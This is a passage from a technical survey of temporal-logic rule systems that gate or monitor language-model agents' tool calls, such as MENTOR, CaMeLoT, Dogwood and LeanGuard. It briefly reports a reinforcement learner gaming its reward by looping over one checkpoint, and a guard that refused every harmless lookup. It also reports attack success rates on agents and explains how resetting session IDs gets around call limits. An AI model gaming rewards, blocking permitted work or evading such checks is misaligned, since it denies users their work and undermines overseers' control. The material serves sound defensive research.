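This algorithm can handle the ban on paying after closing, "always (close implies always not pay)", but not the usual prerequisite, "not pay, weak-until verify", because weak until is neither "next" nor "always". For rules like the prerequisite, an author has to rely on known patterns or the general translation.

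### Do rules for agents run into the gap?

Policies for customer-service agents rarely contain a rule like "every event that agrees with the first on n details also agrees on another". A more natural rule about the first event would require the whole run to keep the settings it started with, such as currency and country. For each yes-or-no setting p, this rule has the short future-time form "always p or always not p".

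A more realistic candidate is a rule with alternatives. Suppose the agent may identify a customer by any of k methods, each with two checks, such as a passport and a selfie, or a phone code and a security question. Call the checks of method i a_i and c_i. The agent may pay only if both checks of at least one method have occurred. For two methods, the past-time rule is:

always (pay implies ((once a1 and once c1) or (once a2 and once c2)))

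An author cannot split the future-time version of the rule by method, because "always (A or B)" is not equivalent to "(always A) or (always B)". One correct translation, though not necessarily the shortest, has a clause for each way of picking one check from every method. Each clause forbids payment until at least one of its picked checks has occurred. With two checks per method, k methods require 2^k clauses, or 1,024 for ten methods.

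But there is a much shorter version. "Once" conditions never lapse, so only the first payment matters, as with a single prerequisite. Each condition can therefore take its weak-until form, and the rule for two methods becomes:

((not pay, weak-until a1) and (not pay, weak-until c1)) or ((not pay, weak-until a2) and (not pay, weak-until c2))

If there are no payments, all four parts are true, and so is the past-time rule. Otherwise, each part is true exactly when the corresponding "once" condition is true at the first payment. Ten methods need only 20 such parts. The same replacement works for any combination of prerequisites joined by "and" and "or", so the gap in length doesn't arise for rules of this kind.

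Revocable approvals are harder because they can lapse. Suppose k managers can each approve payments and withdraw their own approval, and the agent may pay while at least one approval stands. For two managers, the past-time rule is:

always (pay implies ((not revoke1 since approve1) or (not revoke2 since approve2)))

Here the first payment doesn't settle the matter, since both approvals may be gone by the next one. A future-time formula has to start a ban on payments whenever the last remaining approval disappears, and this can happen in several orders. Let "ban" stand for "not pay, weak-until (approve1 or approve2)". The obvious translation has five parts, all of which must be true:

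- ban
- (revoke1 implies ban), weak-until approve2
- (revoke2 implies ban), weak-until approve1
- always (revoke2 implies ((revoke1 implies ban), weak-until approve2))
- always (revoke1 implies ((revoke2 implies ban), weak-until approve1))

The first part covers the time before any approval. The next two cover a revocation by one manager when the other has not yet approved anything. The last two cover revocations by both managers, in either order. With more managers, the translation needs a part for every possible order of revocations by every subset of them.

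| Managers | "Since" conditions in the past-time rule | Parts in the obvious future-time translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 326 |
| 10 | 10 | 9,864,101 |

Naming repeated parts reduces the count to one for each set of managers, but that is still 1,024 for ten.

This growth is not a proved lower bound, and a short translation may exist. The obvious translation of the identification rule also grew exponentially, but a closer look at the rule produced a short one. Counting states cannot rule out the same result here, because a DFA for the approval rule needs only 2^k + 1 states, one for each set of standing approvals and one for a broken rule, and the automaton for a short formula can have that many. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* gives the example "eventually p1 and ... and eventually pn", whose length is proportional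 to n although its smallest automaton has 2^n states.

Putting "always" in front of a future-only version of the rule makes the automaton small here, although it made the automaton very large in the earlier proof. The future-only version is false when evaluated at a payment, because it doesn't depend on any earlier approvals. With "always" in front, it would therefore forbid every payment, and an automaton for that needs only two states.

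Artale and colleagues consider a closely related formula, "eventually ((p1 until q1) and ... and (pn until qn))", which is short in future-time logic. The past-time version they give has n! cases, one for each order in which q1 to qn may occur. Reading the formula backwards turns the "until" conditions into "since" conditions that must all hold at one event, much as a wrong payment requires all k approvals to be missing at once. Artale and colleagues conjecture that no equivalent formula of the form "eventually (pure-past formula)" can be shorter than n!, but this remains unproved.

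A common kind of agent rule has no short form in either logic. Suppose every payment must match an earlier approval in n yes-or-no details, such as whether the account is foreign, whether the amount is over $1,000 and whether the payee is new. Without variables, an author can write one precondition rule for each combination of details, for example "always ((pay and foreign and large and new) implies once (approve and foreign and large and new))". This takes 2^n rules, which is eight for three details and 1,024 for ten.

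Here every formula for the rule must be exponentially long, even if it mixes past and future operators. With three details, an agent can obtain approvals for four of the eight combinations and then make a payment for each of those four. An automaton needs a different state after each of the 70 possible sets of approvals, because otherwise it would also accept approvals for one set followed by payments for another. The number of states is again doubly exponential in n, and any such formula translates into a nondeterministic automaton whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length.

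With variables, the rule's author no longer has this problem. If x stands for all the details of a payment, the rule is "always (pay x implies once approve x)", no matter how many details there are. However, the checker then needs a table of approvals.

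## Obligations and dead ends: what backward-looking rules leave open

An agent that makes no calls satisfies every precondition rule, but the customer gets no money and the case stays open. Something other than these rules has to make the agent finish its work.

### What refusing calls can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. The monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a policy that compares runs. Bans on leaking a secret often require such comparisons, because whether one variable reveals another depends on the values both take in other runs. The monitor also can't observe future steps, and the run may end at any moment, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would have put things right. If it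 rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety property.

The obligation "eventually close" doesn't meet them. It is false after the first event of the example run (verify, approve, revoke, pay, approve, pay, pay), so a monitor enforcing it would have to stop the agent there, before the agent could close anything.

In Schneider's commerce example, once a customer has paid, the monitor stops the seller from doing anything except providing the service. The seller can still do nothing, so no rule of this kind can guarantee the service. Stricter rules don't help, because a monitor that blocks every action satisfies every safety property.

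Schneider's monitor ends the program, whereas a gate for an agent refuses one call and lets the model propose another. Giving a monitor both options doesn't let it enforce any additional policies, and a monitor that can only refuse calls can enforce fewer. Suppose the agent must pay within five calls of an approval, and a manager revokes the approval after the fourth call. The fifth call must then be a payment, but the revocation forbids it. The agent can follow both rules only by making no further calls.

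### Events the gate cannot refuse

If a rule's deadline is five minutes instead of five calls, even ending the run doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. The rule is still a safety property, since every violation occurs at a definite moment. Schneider concludes that some safety properties cannot be enforced.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. They compare two policies:

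- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can refuse the next login, so it can enforce this policy.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops. If three units have passed without a delivery, the policy is still intact. The next tick of the clock breaks it, and the monitor cannot refuse a tick.

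The monitor could avoid late deliveries by refusing all requests, but it would also block runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time. Basin and colleagues therefore require a monitor to stop every violation without stopping any compliant run. This is possible only if each violation is already unavoidable after some event that the monitor can control. They also show that if a finite automaton can describe a policy, software can decide whether that policy is enforceable.

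A gate for a tool-using agent controls the agent's calls, but not the tools' results, the customer's messages, the clock or what managers do outside the agent's tools. For example, the rule "a manager may not revoke an approval after the agent has used it" can be written as "always (revoke implies not once pay)" for a case with one payment. If "revoke" is a call by the agent, the gate can enforce this rule. If managers revoke approvals in another system, the gate can guarantee the rule only by refusing all payments.

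Rules about results have the same problem. Suppose the agent must not send money abroad, but only the result of "pay" shows which country the account is in. By the time the gate receives that result, the money has gone. The rule's author has to use an earlier event that reveals the country, such as a lookup. The rule could then be "always (pay implies once domestic account found)", tracked separately for each payee. In the rule language of MENTOR, the system that supplied the travel-booking rules discussed earlier, Anand and colleagues distinguish propositions that depend only on the proposed call and the history from those that also need the call's outcome. The system can test only the first group before the call runs.

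### Obligations as conditions on closing

A gate cannot make the agent pay, but it can refuse to let the agent close the case until it has paid. The rule "close only if no approval is still unpaid" becomes:

always (close implies not (not pay since approve))

The inner formula is true while an approval is unpaid, so the gate blocks any attempt to close the example case right after the approval at position 5. After the payment at position 6, the agent can close the case.

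The future-time version of the obligation is "always (approve implies eventually pay)". If no event is both an approval and a payment, this formula is true of a finished run exactly when "not (not pay since approve)" is true at the last event. The closing call is treated as the last event, so another rule should forbid approvals after it. The same method works for every obligation LTLf can express, though the past-time condition may be much longer than the original formula.

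The rule above handles revocation badly. Suppose the agent tries to close the example case right after the revocation at position 3. The approval at position 2 is unpaid, so the gate refuses. It also refuses a payment, since the approval no longer stands. The agent could close only after obtaining a new approval and paying, even if the manager withdrew the first one because the shop owed nothing. The condition should therefore treat a revocation as settling the matter:

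always (close implies not (not (pay or revoke) since approve))

The closing condition has no effect if the agent never tries to close. The model may ask the customer a question that goes unanswered, or the program may crash or reach its call limit. In each case, the trace contains no closing, so the rule holds and the monitor reports no violation, even though the approved payment is still outstanding. A developer can partly fix this by allowing the model to end a run only through a "close" or "done" call. The gate then controls every ending that the model chooses, but not crashes and timeouts.

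For those, some other program has to look for unfinished cases and act on them. Basin and colleagues mention later enforcement models in which the monitor can insert its own actions. Inserting an automatic payment would be risky, but inserting a message asking a person to take over the case seems safe enough.

### A dead end

Closing conditions can also combine with other rules to make closing impossible. Give the agent two more tools: "receipt" sends the customer a receipt, and "delete" erases the customer's records. The shop has these rules:

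- always (close implies once receipt)
- always (receipt implies historically not delete)

Deletion has no precondition. The table shows a run in which the agent deletes the records too early.

| Proposed call | Condition | Decision | Can the agent still close the case afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | none | allowed | yes |
| approve | none | allowed | yes |
| pay | verified customer, standing approval | allowed | yes |
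| delete | none | allowed | no |
| receipt | historically not delete | refused | no |
| close | once receipt | refused | no |

The gate applies every rule correctly, but "historically not delete" can never become true again, so the agent can never send a receipt or close the case.

After the deletion, the combination of all three requirements is permanently violated, but checking each one separately doesn't reveal this. Both precondition rules still hold, and "eventually close" looks like any other unfinished obligation.

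Past-time logic can easily express the missing rule, "always (delete implies once receipt)", but it is harder to notice that the policy needs it. One way to find the rule is to work backwards from closing. Two bits describe the situation, one for whether the agent has sent a receipt and one for whether it has deleted the records. Of the four combinations, only "deleted, no receipt" makes closing impossible. The agent can only reach it by deleting the records before sending the receipt, so the policy should forbid that call. Checking four combinations by hand takes a minute, but a longer policy can have far too many to check this way.

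Researchers had already automated this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Software builds the shield by treating the situation as a game between the system and its environment, then excluding every state from which the environment could force a violation. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong.

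The car can reach a point where it breaks the safety rule whatever it does. An agent behind a gate can always keep all its precondition rules by making no further calls, so it reaches a dead end only when there is something it is supposed to achieve and it can't do so without breaking a rule. If nothing requires the agent to close the case, the early deletion causes no problem.

### Masks in reinforcement learning

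*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses precondition rules as an alternative to shields. The designer writes one pure-past formula for each action, and at each step the learner may choose only actions whose formulas are true. Masking removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses, whereas a gate refuses them after the model proposes them.

In one experiment, a simulated boat was supposed to sail laps around a track. It lost one point per step and earned three for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. An ordinary learner collected points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint, and its final progress score was 0 out of a possible 100. The mask allows a move west only if "not (north or west) since (south or east)" is true, meaning the last checkpoint reached was the southern or eastern one. With similar formulas for the other directions,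 the learner sailed proper laps.

In another experiment, a robot served food and drinks at a party. The mask prevented it from serving alcohol to children or serving anyone the same kind of item twice. The comparison robot received extra reward for following these rules but could still break them, and did so a median of 164.5 times. The masked robot also learned to complete all its deliveries sooner.

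In both experiments, the reward makes the learner act, and the mask only removes the wrong ways of earning it. Reward can also teach a learner to avoid dead ends. If closing a case earned points, a learner that deleted records too early would lose those points in training and could learn to send the receipt first. But a language-model agent handling a real case doesn't get thousands of attempts to learn this from.

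Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, which is too weak to rule out the dead end in the receipt example. After the early deletion, the agent can still verify the customer any number of times, but it cannot close the case.

They prove that masks can restrict actions in exactly the same way as any shield, provided the formulas can refer to the same information. In their example, a hot-water tank must always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres, and a valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. An open valve can add up to two litres per second, or six litres in three seconds, so the mask lets the valve open only when the tank holds at most 93 litres. It lets the valve close only when the tank holds at least four litres, because the tank can lose three before the valve may open again. The designer of a mask has to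 work out these limits, whereas for a shield, software derives them from the safety rule and a rough model of the tank.

As printed, the tank formulas also contain a dead end if "open" and "close" are the only actions. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 95 a second later. The agent can't choose "open" because the level is above 93, and it can't choose "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. The limit of 93 litres should not apply while the valve has to stay open.

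Shields also take more computation than masks, which need only their stored bits. To make a shield, the software first has to build an automaton for the future-time rule, and this automaton can be very large.

### MENTOR: blocking dead ends and advising the next step

Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends them to obligations for robots and other learned controllers. Its shield raises the probability of actions that lead towards the goal, and an operator can adjust how strongly it does so, for example when a robot with a low battery has to reach the charging station soon.

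MENTOR (October 2026) applies this method to language-model agents. A language model first translates a written manual into rules about order, obligations and permitted arguments. Software then turns the rules about order and the obligations into a game. The agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the game records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At each position, the software marks two kinds of call:

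- An unsafe call breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable.
- A progressing call brings the agent closer to meeting an open obligation.

If the policy in the receipt example includes an obligation to close the case, deletion is unsafe at the start and sending the receipt is progressing. Once the agent has sent the receipt, deletion becomes safe and closing becomes progressing. MENTOR would therefore block the early deletion even if nobody had written a rule about it.

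A call counts as safe if at least one compliant way of finishing remains. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, because the email service might fail every time the agent tries to send the receipt. A stricter test could require success whatever the tools return, but no call would pass it if a necessary tool might keep failing, so the weaker test seems right for this purpose.

When MENTOR refuses a call, it sends the model the relevant sentence from the manual and a call that would be allowed. In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, and the reply includes the distance-check call with the two cities filled in. If the order is right but an argument is wrong, a constraint solver looks for a permitted value, such as economy class in place of business class. After an allowed call, MENTOR reminds the model of any open obligations.

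MENTOR blocks the "done" call, which ends the run, while obligations are open, but only up to a limit. On the main benchmark, agents could make 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25. A run that ends with "done" may therefore still have open obligations.

This version guides the model with text, which the model can ignore. A second version, for models whose word probabilities are accessible, changes those probabilities while the model writes the tool call. It sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of tools that make progress, with a larger increase each time the model doesn't choose one.

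### MENTOR's results

The main benchmark, MANTRA, contains tasks with written manuals in four domains: company operations, the game Sneaky Sasquatch, and retail and airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other safeguards. AgentSpec checks fixed rules, Progent uses a language model to update its rules during the run, and DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call. The table shows the share of single runs that succeeded, averaged over four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 E4B.

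| Safeguard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, text advice | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, changed probabilities | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

With Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four models when run without a safeguard, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR on operations (84% against 79%) and on retail (51% against 49%).

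A stricter measure is the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. With text advice, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks by this measure, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. On the banking tasks of SOPBench, which the paper calls AgentOrca, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% and Qwen3.6 from 82% to 90%.

The failed runs show why refusal alone is often not enough. In one task, the user asks for a business-class flight that the manual forbids, and the agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. In another task, DynaGuard blocked all 50 of Gemma 4's calls, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user to confirm each one.

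Advice doesn't always work either. In a task from Sneaky Sasquatch, the agent has to check which foods are in stock before feeding a patient. Llama 3.1 kept trying to hand over the milk despite MENTOR's advice to check the stock first. When MENTOR changed the word probabilities instead, the model checked the stock and treated the patient with cheese.

AgentSpec is the closest comparison, because its rules and MENTOR's came from the same procedure. But the two systems differ in several ways, including how they read free text, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the value of advice alone. No experiment isolates the effect of the dead-end check, and it is unclear how often agents would run into dead ends without it.

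Scoring is also difficult. Anand and colleagues left a further benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scorer does not check the arguments of calls. In its patient-intake tasks, when Qwen3 ran without a safeguard, 68% of the runs scored as successful registered a patient with details that did not match the agent's own lookups. With MENTOR's text advice, none did.

Some of the costs are small. A manual needs translating only once, and the researchers used a $100-a-month Claude subscription to do it. During each run, another language model turns the request and any free-text results into events that the rules can refer to. With GPT-4.1, this step cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task.

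Text advice adds little time per call. Changing the probabilities adds more. On operations tasks, Llama 3.1's average time per call rose from 0.59 to 2.26 seconds. Changing the probabilities can also lead to many more calls. On airline tasks, Qwen3's average number of calls rose from 3.1 to 14.2.

Even with correct rules, the system can give wrong advice if the model that reads the text misreads what has happened. In tests on the game Sneaky Sasquatch with Qwen3 as the agent, the agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the reading, but on only 5% when Qwen3 did it without training for the job. A small model trained for the job reached 68%.

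MENTOR also checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it is unsuitable for tasks that require conversation with people. It would not be enough for a customer-service agent that has to ask for missing details.

### Checking a plan before it runs

If the agent writes its whole plan in advance, a program can check the plan for unmet obligations before the first call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. CaMeLoT turns that program into a finite-state model with all its branches and loops, and a standard verification tool checks the model against the rules. If the plan can break a rule, the tool returns a path that does so, and the language model uses this path to revise the plan.

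One rule requires the agent to resolve every incident ticket it creates or escalate the ticket to a response team. A plan that opens a ticket and then stops fails the check, but a gate would miss this failure because there is no call to refuse. In the receipt example, a plan that satisfies all the rules and reaches "close" must put the receipt before any deletion, so the check also excludes the dead end.

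CaMeLoT uses a branching-time logic called CTL, which can distinguish "b happens on every path" from "b happens on some path". A rule can therefore require that action b remain possible after action a, without requiring the agent to do b. For instance, if a user wants a new password only if there are suspicious transactions, the plan must have a branch that contains the call to change the password after the agent has checked the transactions.

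Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that never isolates an infected computer and one that never closes its ticket. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL's checks, which examine one call at a time, rejected one. They chose the faults to fall outside what those checks cover, so the result shows what the method can express but gives little evidence of how often such faults occur.

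The model of the plan leaves out the conditions on branches and loops and treats every branch as possible, so CaMeLoT can reject a plan that would have worked. It can also accept a plan that later fails to meet its obligations, because CaMeL still checks each call during the run, using facts unknown in advance, such as who can read a file. If CaMeL blocks a call halfway through an approved plan, the ticket the plan would have closed may stay open.

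## Past-time rules in systems for language-model agents

Many safeguards for agents implement rules about past events in ordinary program code. Kekatos and colleagues object that developers must then rewrite each policy for each application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse. Several recent systems let developers write such rules as formulas instead. One is Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in the summer of 2026. The AWS rules in earlier sections use this language.

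### Dogwood's operators and events

Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language for rules about who may do what. Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains. Dogwood adds conditions on the agent's earlier tool calls, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

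The two main operators in AWS's *Temporal policies* are "formerly within" and "since within", which are "once" and "since" with time windows. Every condition needs a window. These operators are based on metric first-order temporal logic, where "metric" refers to the time windows and "first-order" to variables that stand for data such as account numbers. According to InfoQ, Dogwood uses a subset of this logic and defines "formerly" and its counting operators as shorthand for longer formulas.

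All three kinds of event (requests, responses and errors) include a call's inputs, but only responses include its outputs, so a rule about what a tool returned has to match a response. One of AWS's policies allows a transfer only to an account number that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. This stops the agent from paying an account it has made up, but an agent that follows a malicious instruction can still look up the wrong customer and then pay them.

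Dogwood can also count the matching events in a window or sum one of their fields, which the basic past-time operators cannot do. The kind of event a rule sums can change what it blocks. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that sums responses allows all three, because the total is still zero when each transfer arrives, while a rule that sums requests stops the third.

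AWS warns that a rule requiring two approvals cannot use "count" to ensure they came from two different people, because "count" counts events. InfoQ lists a separate operator that counts distinct values.

### How the gateway reaches a decision

The tool calls pass through a gateway in Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The gateway's policy engine works outside the model:

1. A tool call arrives with a session ID, which tells the engine which history to use.
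2. The engine evaluates the temporal conditions on that history, including the current request.
3. It passes the results to Cedar as ordinary facts about the request.
4. Cedar allows the call if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.
5. If the call is allowed, the gateway runs the tool and records a response or an error. If not, it records an error.

One published policy closely resembles the rule for revocable approvals. Its three tools are stand-ins: a balance lookup plays the part of the approval, a look at the transaction history plays the revocation, and a transfer is the payment. The policy permits a transfer when this condition is true:

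(not history lookup completed) since within 5 minutes (balance lookup completed)

AWS lists four cases:

| Calls in the session | Decision on the transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| transfer before any balance lookup | deny | nothing has started the "since" |
| balance lookup, transfer | allow | the lookup is recent and nothing has cancelled it |
| history lookup, then transfer | deny | the history lookup cancels the earlier balance lookup |
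| new balance lookup, transfer | allow | the "since" starts again from the new lookup |

The two lookups need their own permits. Without them, the gateway would reject the balance lookup and record an error, so the condition would never become true.

An agent must satisfy every precondition rule for payments, but if there are several permits for payments, it needs to satisfy only one. Suppose a developer writes one permit with the condition "once verify" and another with "not revoke since approve". The agent can then pay after verifying the customer, even without approval. To require both, the developer has to join the conditions with "and" in a single permit. An unconditional permit for payments, perhaps left over from testing, would let the agent pay without meeting either condition.

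LeanGuard, the Lean-based checker by Sankar and colleagues, has a third kind of rule, the "requirement", that avoids this problem. A requirement must hold whenever it applies, whatever the permits allow, so it is a precondition rule in the usual sense.

### Dogwood's limits

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a maximum window of 24 hours. Alternative conditions can be split across policies to stay within the operator limit. For example, if any one of ten managers can approve a payment, ten permit policies with one "since" each can express this rule.

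The maximum window affects permissions and bans differently. With a 24-hour maximum, "once verify" becomes "once within 24 hours verify", so the agent may have to verify the customer again in a longer session, which is inconvenient but safe. "Never pay after closing the case" becomes "do not pay within 24 hours of closing", which allows the payment a day later.

The same is true when a session ends, because a new session starts with an empty history. Earlier approvals no longer count, and bans triggered by earlier actions no longer apply. AWS advises against relying on limits on the number of calls to stop a determined caller, because the caller supplies the session ID and can reset the count by starting a new session. A caller can get around a ban on paying after closing in the same way. A developer who needs a lasting ban should store the case's status in the shop's own records and check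 it there.

Changing the temporal policies also ends the open sessions. The next request in an old session fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. This avoids starting a new rule with the wrong values in its stored bits, but the new session still has no record that the agent closed the case.

InfoQ reports two further drawbacks. Cedar's automated reasoning tools for analysing policies do not work on temporal conditions, which AWS says is why it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Evaluation time can also depend on the length of the event log.

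The logic of the two main operators does not require work that grows with the length of the log. To check for "a balance lookup within the last hour", the engine needs to store only one timestamp, however long the log is. The policy on looked-up accounts needs the latest lookup time for each account, so its table grows with the number of accounts, not the number of calls. For a total over five minutes, the engine can keep one subtotal per second, or about 300 numbers. AWS reports the time spent on temporal rules for each evaluation, so users can see whether that time grows in practice.

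Dogwood's rules also depend on a trustworthy log. The open-source release includes an interpreter for trying out the language, but AWS says the interpreter is not meant for production. According to InfoQ, anyone who builds their own system must add, among other things, reliable timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a strict separation between customers' histories. AWS still lists obligations as a future feature.

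### LeanGuard's proof and test results

To prove that LeanGuard's evaluator is correct, Sankar and colleagues treat the history as a trace that runs from the newest event to the oldest. "Previous" then becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". An existing Lean library defines these future-time operators.

The tests of LeanGuard used five Qwen models and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The policies contain 45 rules, some about history and others about the current state or the customer's consent. With "bare refusal", the agent learns only that the call did not run, while "refusal with reason" also gives it the broken rule and a hint.

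| Tasks completed | Retail | Airline | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Bare refusal | 65.3% | 68.0% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| Refusal with reason | 66.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 70.9% |

The overall loss is statistically significant when the agent receives a bare refusal, but smaller and not significant when the refusal includes a reason. The losses come from retail. One retail rule limits how often the agent may modify an order and is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. It stopped 158 calls, so it may explain part of the difference.

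Without a safeguard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Seventeen of these calls broke a rule about earlier events. With LeanGuard there were no such forbidden calls, as expected, because it runs only the calls its rules allow. The benefit on ordinary tasks is therefore small, although the count leaves out missing consent, which the researchers could not check afterwards.

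The results look more dramatic on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, where the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, most of the protection probably came from the agents having no permission to change anything in this test, not from rules about history. Their success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need changes, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

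Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a permitted version of a refused call, for example a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of their argument values. Such a program cannot help with an unmet prerequisite, because changing the call does not make the missing event happen.

### Several agents with separate histories

Dogwood and LeanGuard evaluate each rule on a single history. When several agents work at the same time and send each other messages, there may be no such history at the moment of decision. An agent knows its own events and those it has learned about from messages, directly or through other agents. Bollig calls these events causally visible, and Causal Past Logic evaluates rules only on them.

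In the earlier example of merging a patch, the agent that decides is the committer. The part of its condition that concerns the tests is:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate, and @TestRunner((status is neither failed nor pending) since status = passed)

"@TestRunner" means "at the latest event of the test agent that is visible here". The first half of the condition compares the patches, and the second checks the test status. A security agent also checks each patch, and the committer applies a condition of the same form to that agent, with "cleared" in place of "passed" and "critical" in place of "failed".

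The word "pending" prevents a subtle mistake. Suppose the test agent passes patch A and then starts on patch B:

| Test agent's event | Patch | Status | not failed since passed | neither failed nor pending since passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | pending | false | false |
| 2 | A | passed | true | true |
| 3 | B | pending | true | false |

At event 3, the patch is already B, but A's result still makes the shorter formula true. If the committer considers B then, both halves of the condition hold and the committer merges an untested patch. With "pending" in the formula, the start of each new test cancels the old result.

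Reports can also arrive out of order. Suppose the test agent reports "passed" and then "failed" for the same patch, but the "failed" message arrives first. A committer that records reports as they arrive will treat "passed" as the latest result. Bollig's monitors avoid this with vector clocks. Each agent counts the events it knows of from every agent, including itself, and attaches these counts to each message along with the current truth values of the formulas. The "passed" message has a lower count for the test agent than the "failed" message, so the committer knows it is older and keeps the newer values.

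After merging the incoming values, an agent updates its own formulas with the same rules as a monitor for a single log.

Bollig proves that the value an agent computes this way always equals the value the logic defines for the formula at that event. Lean has checked the theorem and the mathematical description of the monitor, but not the Python program that runs it. The theorem also does not guarantee that the committer knows everything that has happened, since a failure report may still be on its way.

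The fixed-memory result carries over only partly. Each agent stores a fixed number of truth values, proportional to the number of agents times the number of subformulas. But the counts in the vector clocks grow throughout the run, and Bollig cites a proof that no fixed amount of memory is enough in general.

If the committer has received nothing from the test agent, any comparison with that agent's status is false. "Not (@TestRunner.status = failed)" is then true, so a rule in this form would allow a merge before any test results arrive. The published condition avoids this because it requires a pass.

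### Conversations as traces

TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies past-time rules to conversations. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, the system treats each message as an event, translates messages into propositions, and uses a monitor to check safety rules written in past-time logic. Nikolaou and colleagues add that the rules cover the conversation up to the moment of the check.

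Rules for conversation can have the same form as rules for tool calls. For example, an assistant might be allowed to discuss an account only if "once identity confirmed" is true. The propositions are harder to evaluate, though. A program can tell from a tool call whether it is a payment, but the system has to interpret a customer's words to decide whether they have confirmed their identity or withdrawn their consent. If it misreads a message, the monitor will apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. MENTOR's results depended heavily on which model did this kind of interpretation.

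*SoK* also marks out which rules the logic can express. One of its examples is that an alarm must go off within k steps of a change in a system's behaviour. This sounds like an obligation, but a monitor can check it by looking back once the deadline has arrived. For two steps, the rule is:

always (yesterday yesterday change implies (alarm or yesterday alarm or yesterday yesterday alarm))

Plain past-time logic cannot express rules such as a limit on the rate of false alarms over the last hour, because its formulas cannot calculate with numbers. *SoK* recommends a logic that can count and add, as Dogwood's can.

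### Agent-C: first-order rules and a solver

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, expresses the same kind of prerequisite without temporal operators, using a "Before" predicate that compares times directly. It translates "verify this customer before paying them" into a first-order formula requiring that for every time t at which the agent pays a customer, there is an earlier time t′ at which it verified that customer. The temporal formula "always (pay x implies yesterday once verify x)" has the same meaning.

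Agent-C has no counterpart to "since", and its predicates cannot always make up for it. Compare two runs:

- approve, revoke, pay, approve
- approve, revoke, approve, pay, approve

The agent pays while an approval is in force only in the second run. "Before", "After" and "Seq" each compare the order of two calls, and whichever two tools they compare, each has the same truth value on both runs. So if the calls carry no further data, no combination of these predicates can express "not revoke since approve". A developer would have to write a rule that looks up the approval's status in the shop's records, which Agent-C supports.

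To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of earlier events and uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, to look for a continuation of the run that would satisfy all the rules. Agent-C discards the call unless Z3 finds that one exists. A simple search of the list would be enough for "Before" rules, since no later event can make up for a missing verification. The solver is useful for obligations, such as "After" rules that require the agent to close every file it opens, and for combinations of rules. In the example with the deleted records, Agent-C could refuse the early deletion if the rules also required the agent to close the case.

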